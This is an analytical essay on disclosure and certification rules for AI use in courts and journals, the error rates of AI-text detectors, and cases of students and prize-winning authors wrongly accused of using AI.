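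Some journals have restricted formulaic papers based on open health datasets, the kind behind the roughly 47-fold surge described earlier. Such a paper uses a public survey of thousands of people's health to report a link between one disease and one habit or blood measurement. With 100 measurements and 100 diseases there are 10,000 possible pairs, and about 500 will pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance alone. A check for fabrication would miss these false findings because nobody has to lie to produce them.

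Journals could sensibly require authors to confirm the association in a second dataset, or to say in advance which pair of variables they would test and why. Most chance findings would fail in a second dataset, and naming the pair in advance prevents people from testing thousands of pairs and reporting only those that appear to be linked. A flat refusal would also exclude sound papers, such as a careful study of a disease that only one survey covers. It would fall hardest on researchers who can't afford to collect their own data, for whom free datasets are the main way into the field. To learn how much sound work it was losing, a journal could accept a random sample of the papers it would have refused and have somebody test the findings on new data.

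The third class is clinical trials that might be included in systematic reviews. The case for screening them is strong because a review passes false data on to doctors. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identifies 17 reviews that each cited at least three articles from paper mills. One of these reviews was later a source for a US government rule that added uterine cancer to the list of illnesses related to the World Trade Center attack. The rule may be right on other evidence, but errors are hard to correct once they have passed from articles to a review to a rule.

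Screeners go through a checklist for each trial that covers registration, ethics approval, plausible recruitment and the authors' other retractions. A trial that fails stays out of the review until its authors answer the questions. In pregnancy and childbirth research, 95 of 374 trials failed, but that figure alone doesn't show how many sound trials the checklist excluded. Assuming the checklist catches every invented trial, it wrongly excluded about 7% of the sound trials if 20% of all the trials were invented, and about 17% if only 10% were. To estimate the real rate, somebody would need patient records for a sample of the trials that failed and of those that passed.

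Researchers who ran older trials are at a particular disadvantage, because registration was uncommon then and their records may no longer exist. A reviewer can limit the damage by reporting the pooled result both with and without the doubtful trials. If the two results agree, honest researchers lose little. If they differ, the reviewer has shown readers, without accusing anyone, that the conclusion depends on trials nobody has been able to verify.

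## Rules that require people to declare AI use

Editors and judges who can't check everything can use a disclosure rule to decide what to check. People who used AI say so, and staff concentrate on their work because it is more likely to contain something invented. A disclosure doesn't show whether the work is accurate, so the rule is useful only if somebody then checks the declared work more closely and can safely spend less time on the rest.

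Suppose a court receives 4,000 briefs a year. AI drafted 1,600 of them, and 5% of those cite an invented case, while none of the other briefs do, so 80 briefs, or 2% of the total, are bad. If every AI user declares, clerks can check 1,600 briefs and skip 2,400, which saves $120,000 at $50 a check without letting any more bad briefs through. If only one AI user in 40 declares, the clerks have 40 declared briefs, two of them bad, and 3,960 undeclared ones, of which 78, or almost 2%, are bad. In the earlier example, checking was worth its cost when more than 1.5% of briefs were bad, so the clerks should check everything, just as they would have without the rule.

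More generally, let a be the share of submissions that AI drafted, b the share of those that contain a fabrication, and r the share of AI users who declare. The fabricated share among undeclared submissions is then

ab(1 − r) / (1 − ar).

With the numbers above, it falls below 1.5% once about 36% of AI users declare. Compliance can be patchy, but it can't be negligible.

This assumes that people who declare are as careless as people who don't. But a lawyer who reads and follows a court's practice notices probably also looks up the cases. Suppose half of the AI users declare and all 80 bad briefs come from the other half. Then none of the declared briefs contain invented cases, 2.5% of the undeclared ones do, and a clerk who checked only the declared briefs would miss all 80.

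### Canada's Federal Court

Canada's Federal Court has required declarations of AI use since 20 December 2023. Its revised notice of May 2024, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings*, requires lawyers and self-represented litigants who file a document containing AI-generated content to say so in its first paragraph and to identify the paragraphs AI generated. The court applied the rule to both groups because it thought it unfair to rely on lawyers' existing professional duties while putting extra duties only on people without a lawyer. The court promises in the notice that a declaration will not, in itself, lead it to draw an adverse inference.

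By November 2024, Canada's Federal Court had received two declarations of AI-generated content, one in English and one in French, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases. Two judges recorded videos to explain the rule, according to Schmitz (2024), *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reports that Chief Justice Paul Crampton put the total for 2024 at "three or four" in almost 28,000 filings, or roughly one in 8,000. Even if only 1% of filings contained AI-generated content, about one in 80 of those filings included the required declaration.

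Crampton suggested that people were not using AI, did not know about the rule, or were ignoring it. The first explanation is hard to believe. In an October 2025 interview (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*), he says that more than half the room raise their hands when conference speakers ask who uses AI. We can't calculate a compliance rate from this, because some of them will use AI only for things the rule exempts. Crampton still described declarations as very few in the interview and gave no new count.

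By then the court had begun to impose costs. In June 2025, in *Hussein v Canada*, it could not find several authorities that an immigration lawyer had cited. The lawyer disclosed using Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration practitioners, only after several directions from the court, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. The tool had invented two cases and cited a third for something it did not decide. The judge called generative AI a "perfectly valid tool" but ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally for failing to disclose its use. A month later another judge removed a self-represented litigant's motion record from the file and ordered $500 in costs over an invented case, as Schofield (2025) reports in *Federal Court judge strikes SRL’s submission in employment dispute*. Crampton warned that larger awards and contempt proceedings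 could follow.

Both times, the court discovered the AI use because of an invented case. Someone who uses AI, checks everything and declares nothing leaves no such evidence. The threat of a penalty therefore mainly affects people whom the court could punish for the fabrication anyway, and has little effect on careful users who don't declare. Suppose a lawyer who declares AI use spends $20 worth of time answering an opponent's extra questions. A $100 penalty outweighs that only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. The embarrassment probably matters more than the $100, but a careful user has little reason to expect either.

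The promise of no adverse inference does not remove this disadvantage, because it binds only the court. Crampton says the aim is for the other side to examine the citations and evidence more closely, and Justice Alan Diner, who chairs the court's technology committee, hopes that opposing lawyers will do most of the checking. The extra scrutiny should do a careful lawyer little harm, but a lawyer who does not declare AI use avoids it.

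*Federal Court notes 'historic backlog' in update to immigration case guidelines* (Khan, 2026) reports that new immigration cases may exceed 30,000 in 2026 and that the court has lengthened a filing deadline because it lacks resources. Declarations could especially help a court this overloaded, but it has little time to pursue people who don't make them.

Few Canadian courts and tribunals require people to declare AI use. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that 19 of them require disclosure, six prohibit some use of AI, and 167 have no AI policy.

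### Which uses to declare

Some non-compliance probably comes from confusion. The Federal Court's notice requires a declaration when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when AI only suggests changes to a person's writing and the person makes them by hand. Diner advises people to ask whether AI is doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. By that test, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it, even after reading and confirming every one. The notice does not require a declaration from a lawyer who writes a paragraph, asks a chatbot to criticise it and retypes it along the suggested lines.

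Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, objected when the notice first appeared. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, he sees no cogent reason for a declaration when a person has properly verified the content. A court might reply that it can't tell whether anyone did, but the declaration records only that AI wrote paragraphs 20 to 30, not whether anyone checked them.

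Legal research software is even harder to classify. Diner said in 2024 that the rule did not cover it, but the tool in *Hussein* was sold for legal research and invented cases as chatbots do. In England, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, was divided over whether rules should cover such software. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, published in February 2026, warns that as developers build AI into legal tools, it may soon be difficult to tell when a lawyer has used AI.

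If AI has a hand in 95% of briefs, even perfect compliance with disclosure rules will not help much. Clerks could skip checking only 5% of briefs, compared with 60% when AI drafts 40% of them.

A disclosure rule can stay useful for longer if it names a specific use of AI that people can recognise. Since September 2026, Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board has required parties to disclose any use of AI for translation or transcription, though not for spelling or formatting. Its *Practice notice: Use of artificial intelligence in IRB proceedings* (2026) also reminds parties that every translation needs a declaration from a human translator, who must mention any help from AI. People know whether they used AI to translate a document, and the Board can use the answer because someone who speaks the language can compare the two versions.

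### Journals' policies and authors' behaviour

Journals adopted disclosure rules on a much larger scale. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 did not mention it. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. They also estimated the share of AI-written text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers the journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. The share grew at about the same pace in journals with and without policies.

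The main method estimates the share of abstracts written by AI rather than judging individual papers. It relies on language models using certain adjectives more often than people do. Suppose one adjective appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of those written by AI. If it appears in 3% of this month's abstracts, AI probably wrote about a fifth of them, since 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The method considers all adjectives at once and picks the AI share that makes the observed frequencies most likely.

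He and Bu compared their monthly estimates with three other measures. The correlation was 0.94 with a count of 110 words typical of AI, 0.98 with a method that compares word frequencies with a forecast from 2021 and 2022, and 0.66 with ZeroGPT, a commercial detector they ran on 30 abstracts a month. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two series that stay flat until ChatGPT's release and then climb will correlate strongly. The comparisons leave little doubt that AI writing increased a great deal, but its exact level is much less certain. He and Bu acknowledge that formulaic technical prose, or the style of people writing in a second language, can look like AI. They also cannot distinguish polishing from ghostwriting.

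Another weakness of the comparison between journals is that He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that acted at the end of 2024 therefore counts the same as one that acted in early 2023, even though the later policy came too late for most of the papers. They acknowledge that the policies' effects may not have shown up yet.

Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so whether authors disclose is a better test of these policies than whether growth in AI use slows. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, when the estimated AI share was still about 40 times as high, or around 17%.

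That ratio is rough. The 17% describes a whole body of text, and the AI-written sentences could be concentrated in a few papers or spread thinly over many. The count of 76 probably misses some disclosures, because it covers only methods and acknowledgements sections, and some journals ask for a statement just before the references, in a cover letter or in the submission system. But even if the true disclosure rate were five times as high, it would be only about an eighth of the estimated use.

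Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of journals had one, so these small numbers are no evidence that having a policy made authors more likely to disclose.

Asking each author directly seems to work better. The BMJ Group's journals ask about AI use on their submission form, and about 6% of some 25,000 manuscripts submitted in 2024 came with a disclosure, according to figures presented at a congress on peer review in 2025. That is more than ten times the rate He and Bu found in published papers at the start of 2025. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one covers medical submissions and the other published papers from every field. Still, a form is likely to do better, because authors can overlook a paragraph in a journal's guidelines but have to answer a question on the form. An author who used AI and ticks "no" has also made a false statement,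 which is harder to excuse than an omission. The real rate of AI use is probably well above 6%.

A disclosure also needs enough detail for a reader to use it. He and Bu state that two AI models classified the journals' policies, that people settled the cases where the models disagreed, and that other models polished the language. A sceptical reader can see that the classification is worth re-checking, but not the polishing. They would have learned almost nothing from a statement such as "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript".

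### The trust penalty

He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose AI use because they expect reviewers to think less of them, and they cite experiments that support this fear. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations, such as professors, analysts and investment funds, that had or had not disclosed using AI for a task. Disclosure lowered trust throughout, by roughly 16% to 20% in several of the experiments. Schilke and Reimann attribute this mainly to a feeling that using AI for the task was not quite legitimate.

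The loss of trust from disclosing AI use persisted when disclosure was mandatory, so an institution can't remove it just by requiring everyone to declare. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use, which gives people some reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a person who cares only about being trusted should disclose only when the chance of exposure is above one half. Software that tries to detect AI writing might raise that chance, but it could also lead to false accusations against people who never used AI.

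Judges and editors may behave differently from participants in an experiment, because they can test the work itself. Disclosure rules are also meant to cause some loss of trust, so that readers check declared work more carefully. The harm comes when a reader has checked the work, found it sound and still marks it down. A journal could largely prevent this by showing the disclosure to the staff who check references and data, and withholding it from reviewers until they have judged the paper's quality. This is easy if authors disclose on a submission form, but impossible if the declaration has to be in the document's first paragraph, where the Federal Court wants it.

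The penalty may depend on who is judging. Schilke and Reimann found it weaker, though still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate. In separate experiments, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that observers judged people who used AI at work to be lazier and less competent. But when managers chose between job candidates, those who often used AI did not penalize candidates for using it. If that holds for judges and reviewers, the penalty should shrink as more of them use AI. Both sets of experiments date from a time when fewer people used AI, so their figures may already be too high. Checking this would require repeating the experiments with the same design.

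The same changes that make it safer to declare AI use also make the declaration less useful. By the time nobody distrusts people for declaring AI use, most submissions will probably need a declaration, so it will hardly help a clerk decide what to check.

### Certification instead of disclosure

A certificate avoids some of these problems. The signer states that they have verified the work and take responsibility for it, whether or not AI helped. If everyone has to sign, nobody is singled out and no one has to define AI. Some courts require certification, others disclosure, and some both. The American, Australian and English examples below come from the Civil Justice Council, and the Canadian ones from the Federal Court and Macintosh Zheng.

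| Where | What the filer must state | Who must state it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | Which paragraphs AI generated | AI users |
| Northern District of Texas | On the first page, that AI helped prepare the brief | AI users |
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Which portions AI wrote, which tool and how, and that every citation is accurate | AI users |
| New South Wales Supreme Court, written submissions | That all authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant | AI users |
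| Ontario, factums (written arguments) | That the authorities are authentic | Everyone |

Judge Arteaga's order requires the most, but careful AI users still have to identify themselves, with all the disadvantages that brings. Under the order, someone who invents a case without AI, or copies a bad citation from an old brief, has nothing extra to sign. Ontario requires its certificate from all of these people.

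In 2023, the US Fifth Circuit proposed a rule that combined disclosure with human review. Filers would have had to certify either that no generative AI had helped draft the document or that a human had checked everything the AI produced for accuracy. Only filers who used AI would have had to certify accuracy, which would have disclosed their use. Federal lawyers already vouch for their filings under rules such as Rule 11, so the proposal would mainly have added disclosure. The court dropped it in 2024.

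England's Civil Justice Council reached a similar conclusion. Its interim report proposed that a named lawyer's professional responsibility should be enough for written arguments and for statements of case, which set out each side's claims. The working group worried that requiring lawyers to declare AI use would raise the question of which uses to declare, prompt further questions in court and cause delay. It also worried that if lawyers had to name the tool they had used, people might think some of the responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software.

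The final report, published in October 2026, kept to this position. It makes 15 recommendations and rejects both a general duty for lawyers to declare AI use and a duty to identify their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It also rejects making parties ask the court's permission to use AI, according to Carolino (2026), *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. The working group wants a new practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules, to clarify lawyers' duty to verify their work and the penalties for misusing AI.

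The Council is right that who takes responsibility for a legal argument matters more than how it was produced, but signing a document does little to make a lawyer check it. Lawyers had already signed the briefs in *Mata*, *Whiting* and hundreds of other cases. A certificate that names a specific act, such as looking up each authority, might work better because it reminds a hurried lawyer of that step when filing. But lawyers may sign the certificate as automatically as people accept a website's terms.

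There is little evidence on whether these rules work. Macintosh Zheng's count of Canadian decisions with fictitious citations rose from 111 in March 2026 to 186 in early July, so the country's mixture of rules has not stopped them. Comparing provinces before and after Ontario adopted its certificate would test certification better, especially if the comparison separated lawyers from people representing themselves.

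Courts can also ask about AI use in individual cases. According to October 2025 guidance for judges in England, lawyers generally have no reason to mention responsible AI use, but judges may sometimes ask them to confirm that they have verified their research. Singapore's courts can ask filers to declare that they followed Singapore's guidance, and judges in British Columbia's Provincial Court can ask for disclosure. Under this approach, most careful users don't have to declare anything. Lawyers who answer evasively also risk punishment, and those in *Lnu v. Blanche* were suspended after evasive answers about AI. But a judge has to become suspicious before asking, so this approach does little to find fabrications that nobody notices.

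### Witnesses and experts

The Civil Justice Council wants declarations about AI use in evidence. A witness statement is meant to tell the court what the witness remembers, in the witness's own words. If a chatbot turns "I think the car was going quite fast" into "the vehicle was travelling at excessive speed", the witness may sign the statement without noticing that it no longer expresses doubt.

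The interim report proposed that the lawyer should declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. In the final report, the witness makes the declaration. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) gives the test for a statement as whether AI "generated or influenced its substantive content". The working group said it was concerned with the result, not with which tool a person used.

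Every witness of fact would make the same declaration, so nobody would stand out by making it, and a witness couldn't comply by staying silent. In these respects it resembles the BMJ's form more than the Canadian declaration. But it works almost as a ban, because a witness can't honestly sign it if AI influenced their statement. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that "influenced" could cover even routine preparation and research. For example, a solicitor might use AI to summarise a thousand emails and then ask the witness about the five it picked out. The witness would still use their own words, but AI would have helped determine what they talked about. The practice direction will need to specify whether that counts as influence.

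The Council recommends that expert witnesses be allowed to use AI, but that they disclose where it generated or influenced the substance of a report, in enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence. Disclosure directs scrutiny here because the opponent can cross-examine experts on their methods. The interim report cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% of whom had used AI in the role. It also mentions *Kohls v. Ellison*, an American case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally submitted misinformation. By early November 2026, a judge had already told experts to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

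Self-represented litigants were outside the working group's remit, and relying on lawyers' professional responsibility does not help them. The interim report noted that a declaration would at least alert the court to AI use, but that litigants might ignore the requirement and that discouraging AI could hurt people who have no other help. The final report calls for the Council and the committee that writes the court rules to urgently consider guidance for these litigants.

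Macintosh Zheng points to two Canadian tribunals with practical approaches. The Social Security Tribunal tells people in plain language to search for each case in legal databases and warns that a case they can't find may not exist. British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board asks anyone who finds a mistake in their own filing to correct it immediately. Almost no policies explain what to do in that situation, though most explain what happens to people who get caught.

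## Detecting AI-written text and accusing people wrongly

Because so few people declare AI use, many institutions now run submissions through software that estimates it. The best detectors are very good at distinguishing text that a person wrote alone from text that a model wrote alone. They struggle with text that a person wrote and a model revised, which is a large share of what people submit.

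### How a detector reaches a verdict

One method measures how predictable a text is. A language model reads it and calculates how probable each word was, given the words before it. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

so a text in which every word had a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Language models favour probable words, which makes low perplexity a sign of machine writing. But plain human prose also has low perplexity, and so does any text that the model saw many times in training. That may be why the detector ZeroGPT declared the US Constitution AI-written in 2023, an episode that *America Has a Pangram Problem* recounts. Newer free tools adjust for this. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, compares the text with alternative wordings of it.

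Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are trained classifiers. Their makers collect large numbers of human texts, have AI models write a counterpart to each, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. The network uses whatever differences it finds, so an accused author usually can't learn why the detector flagged the text.

A watermark is a pattern added to text as a model writes it. The company running the model can use a secret key to bias its word choices, or someone can hide an instruction in a document that makes a model use particular phrases. Checking for watermarks rarely leads to false accusations, but it misses text from models that don't add the pattern or that ignore the instruction.

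A classifier gives each text a score, and the user flags texts that score above a chosen cutoff. Testers usually run the detector on texts that people certainly wrote and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed. A higher cutoff flags fewer honest authors but misses more AI text. In practice, customers of the commercial tools have less control over how many texts are flagged. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, raised the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the share of recent research abstracts that GPTZero flagged fell only from 10.1% to 8.6%.

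Which labels count as AI matters more. Both companies sort texts into AI, human and something in between. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of university applications, found very few false positives for GPTZero's "AI" label. Counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts too raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

### Tests on human, AI-written and edited text

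In one of the most detailed tests, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 peer reviews from 2017 or earlier, before AI chatbots were available, and used seven AI models to write new reviews of the same papers or polish the old ones. Karr and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used 23 model versions to rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. They also ran 5,000 unaltered abstracts through Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period.

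| Test | Human text flagged | AI text missed | Human text that AI polished, flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, peer reviews | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 1% | Pangram 1.7%, GPTZero 4.2% | Pangram 3.1%, GPTZero 3.4% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–2015 | Both 0% | Pangram 2.6%, GPTZero 15.7% | Pangram 64%, GPTZero 38% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, abstracts | Pangram 0.02% | Not tested | Pangram missed most rewrites by one new model |
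| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, web pages | Pangram 0.01% | Pangram 29% of non-English text | Not tested |

The results in the first column are impressive, but they may make the detectors look better than they are. Saha and colleagues warn that the old reviews they used may have been in the detectors' training data, and the same could be true of the old abstracts. The free detectors they tried did worse, and the best of the three, Fast-DetectGPT, caught only 70% of fully AI-written reviews.

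The figures for polished text range from 3% to 64%, mostly because the tests used different definitions of polishing. Saha and colleagues told the models to improve grammar and clarity without changing the content. Karr and colleagues call their version light editing, but their instruction was to improve the prose, make it sound more human and make at least some changes, which encourages a model to rewrite every sentence. A detector that flags the result is correct about the wording but can't determine that the ideas were the author's.

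If AI polishing is allowed, even a 3% error rate can lead to many wrongful accusations. Saha and colleagues cite data suggesting that nearly two-thirds of people's writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to change text they supplied. NeurIPS had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished a genuine review with AI, a 3% error rate would have produced more than 2,250 wrongful accusations. Under a total ban on AI use, the same detectors would mostly err by classifying polished reviews as human.

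Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of untouched abstracts from 2023–2025, with rates ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. They suggest that detectors are biased against the long, academic words of the humanities, but Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015. Unless theologians' style changed a lot in ten years, or the older abstracts were in Pangram's training data, it is more likely that many recent authors used AI.

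A person can try to escape detection with a "humanizer", software that rewrites AI text to look human. Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the AI text that Karr and colleagues ran through Undetectable AI, a humanizer that anybody can buy. When Saha and colleagues disguised AI reviews with a different paraphrasing method, the two detectors still labelled 93% and 87% of them as AI or mixed. So how well evasion works depends on the tool.

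Detectors also miss text from new models. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on the next one. The detectors usually caught over 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. They failed where the new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model version, fixed the misses but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

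Detectors can also contradict each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and they disagreed on 118. In 108 of those, Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human, which fits GPTZero's higher miss rate. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, describes one article that Pangram labelled 100% AI-generated, although an older version of Pangram, used to build the researchers' database, had labelled it "mixed". The article's author said she sometimes pasted in AI-edited text, so "mixed" may have been more accurate.

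### Writers working in a second language

In 2023 a Stanford study found that many detectors consistently misjudged the work of non-native English writers as AI-generated. Tools that relied on predictability were prone to this error because people writing in a second language tend to use common words. The finding no longer holds for the best tools. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), most studies of Pangram, which was not available when the Stanford study was done, have found no false positives on non-native English writing.

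But none of the tests in the table covered the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-software company, which many universities use. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a non-native English speaker at an English university who mentioned at a misconduct hearing that they had found synonyms through Google. The panel took that as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman who reviewed the case found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

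People writing in a second language also have more reason to ask AI to correct or translate their work, and the tests show that this can get honest work flagged. The bias against these writers has probably shifted from their writing style to their use of AI help.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written submissions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. An institution receives 1,000 submissions, 200 of them AI-written. The detector flags 180 of those and 8 of the 800 others, so 96% of its flags are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 10 of the 980 others. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, more than a third of the people it flags are innocent.

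| Share AI-written | Human work wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| 2% | 0.02%, Pangram's rate on old abstracts | 18 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 2% | 3%, roughly the rate on polished reviews | 18 | 29 | 62% |

The last row describes an institution that allows AI polishing, where every honest author has used it. A buyer therefore needs the detector's error rate on the kind of text people submit, since a vendor's figure for unaided human writing can be a hundred times too low.

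Small error rates also add up when institutions check the same person repeatedly. A student who submits 40 pieces of work to a detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a person's style stays much the same. Most students would then never get a wrong flag, but a few would get several, and a disciplinary panel could easily mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first.

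Even a correct flag shows only that a model probably produced the wording, not that anything in the text is invented. In the earlier court example, 5% of the 1,600 AI-drafted briefs cited an invented case. A perfect detector would flag all 1,600, so a court that rejected flagged briefs would throw out 1,520 sound ones, or 19 for every bad one. The court could tell the sound briefs from the bad ones by looking up their citations.

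### Students who had to prove they wrote their work

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay he had written with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. The professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied that AI had written it, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and the official who issued that decision also rejected his appeal. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the family hired a lawyer after learning that a second offence could mean expulsion.

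In January 2026, fourteen months after the accusation, a court annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it. The ruling is narrower than CBS News's report that the court had found Newby did not use AI. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) relied on an email in which the professor seemed to back away from the charge, and on procedural faults. Newby had no adviser, nobody considered the other detectors' results, and the appeal went to the person who had made the decision. The judge did not decide whether Turnitin was reliable, and did not grant the request for tuition and costs. The parents' detector results were also weak evidence, since one of their tools was ZeroGPT.

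Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university called those figures substantially overstated but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. That share is only a rough guide to how often it accused people wrongly, because some students whose referrals it dismissed may have used AI and some it punished may not have.

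Students told Bergin they had to prove their innocence. The university asked for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice it says it has since ended. One student paramedic produced dozens of pages of evidence against a report that scored an essay 84% AI. When the student asked for the university's other evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she thinks this is partly why she didn't get one. The university says it dismissed any case resting on Turnitin alone, but the documents Bergin saw indicate that it regularly relied on only the Turnitin report. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

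The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles student complaints in England and Wales. Its *AI and academic misconduct* describes another student with autism, who offered planning notes for an essay and explained that the software that flagged it had wrongly flagged an earlier one. The panel gave a mark of zero, and the university rejected the appeal. The OIA found that the panel had not properly considered the student's evidence and had not shared some of its own. The university then reconsidered the case and cleared the student. In a second case, a university treated faulty references as strong evidence of AI use, although the student had supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university later agreed to reconsider.

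Some universities called students to an oral examination, which should be a better test than software. But an international student who failed one complained that the long delay since submission had affected their recall, and the OIA upheld the complaint. According to the University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, a hearing there lasted about five minutes, and an official told the student that the technology was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

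The OIA's *Casework note* says that the OIA still receives few AI complaints. That may mean that most universities handle accusations well, or that few students have the stamina to complain to an ombudsman after losing an appeal. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a count of accusations, which universities seldom publish.

### Accusations against authors

In October 2026 Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Days later *The Atlantic* reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of his winning story as AI-generated. The only exception was an excerpt from another author's poem (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations and adds new rules*). Kundizeza denied using AI. The organisers spent a month interviewing him, the judges and the original publisher, and hired a digital forensics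 investigator to examine the drafts. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the investigator found four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of work, the review found no evidence of AI use, and the award stood.

The review's evidence is good but not conclusive, because someone can type AI text into a document over 27 hours. *The Atlantic* also had a serious argument. It told NPR that the same detector had classified all 25 previous winners as fully human, so the tool does not simply misread prizewinning African fiction. But a journalist who tests enough stories will eventually find a false positive, even with a detector that errs once in 5,000 texts, and it will look as convincing as a correct result. Pangram's error rates on abstracts and web pages also may not hold for short stories. On this evidence, nobody should treat Kundizeza as having cheated.

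The Commonwealth Short Story Prize cleared its 2026 winner, Jamir Nazir, after a similar review. Other authors lost opportunities without anyone establishing whether they had used AI. Reuters' *France's prestigious Goncourt prize drops novel after author accused of using AI* (2026) reports that the organisers removed Thélyson Orélien's novel from their longlist, although he denied using AI. OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the publisher Minotaur cancelled Jerry Valade's contract after detectors raised suspicions and it could not verify the manuscript. Minotaur was worried about copyright, so it had a reason to care how the novel was written, however good it was. Still, an author who can't prove they didn't use AI bears the whole loss. Kundizeza kept the prize partly because the drafts still existed.

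### AI-written peer reviews

Pangram's makers estimated that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Saha and colleagues doubt the figure, because detectors sometimes label reviews that were only polished with AI as fully AI-generated. Those errors alone would lower the estimate only slightly. If all the other reviewers had polished their text with AI and Pangram had wrongly flagged 3.1% of those reviews, the true share would still be about 19%. The larger uncertainty is over reviewers who gave a model their main points and let it write the rest. If Pangram labels many of those reviews "AI", the share with no human judgement in them could be well below 21%.

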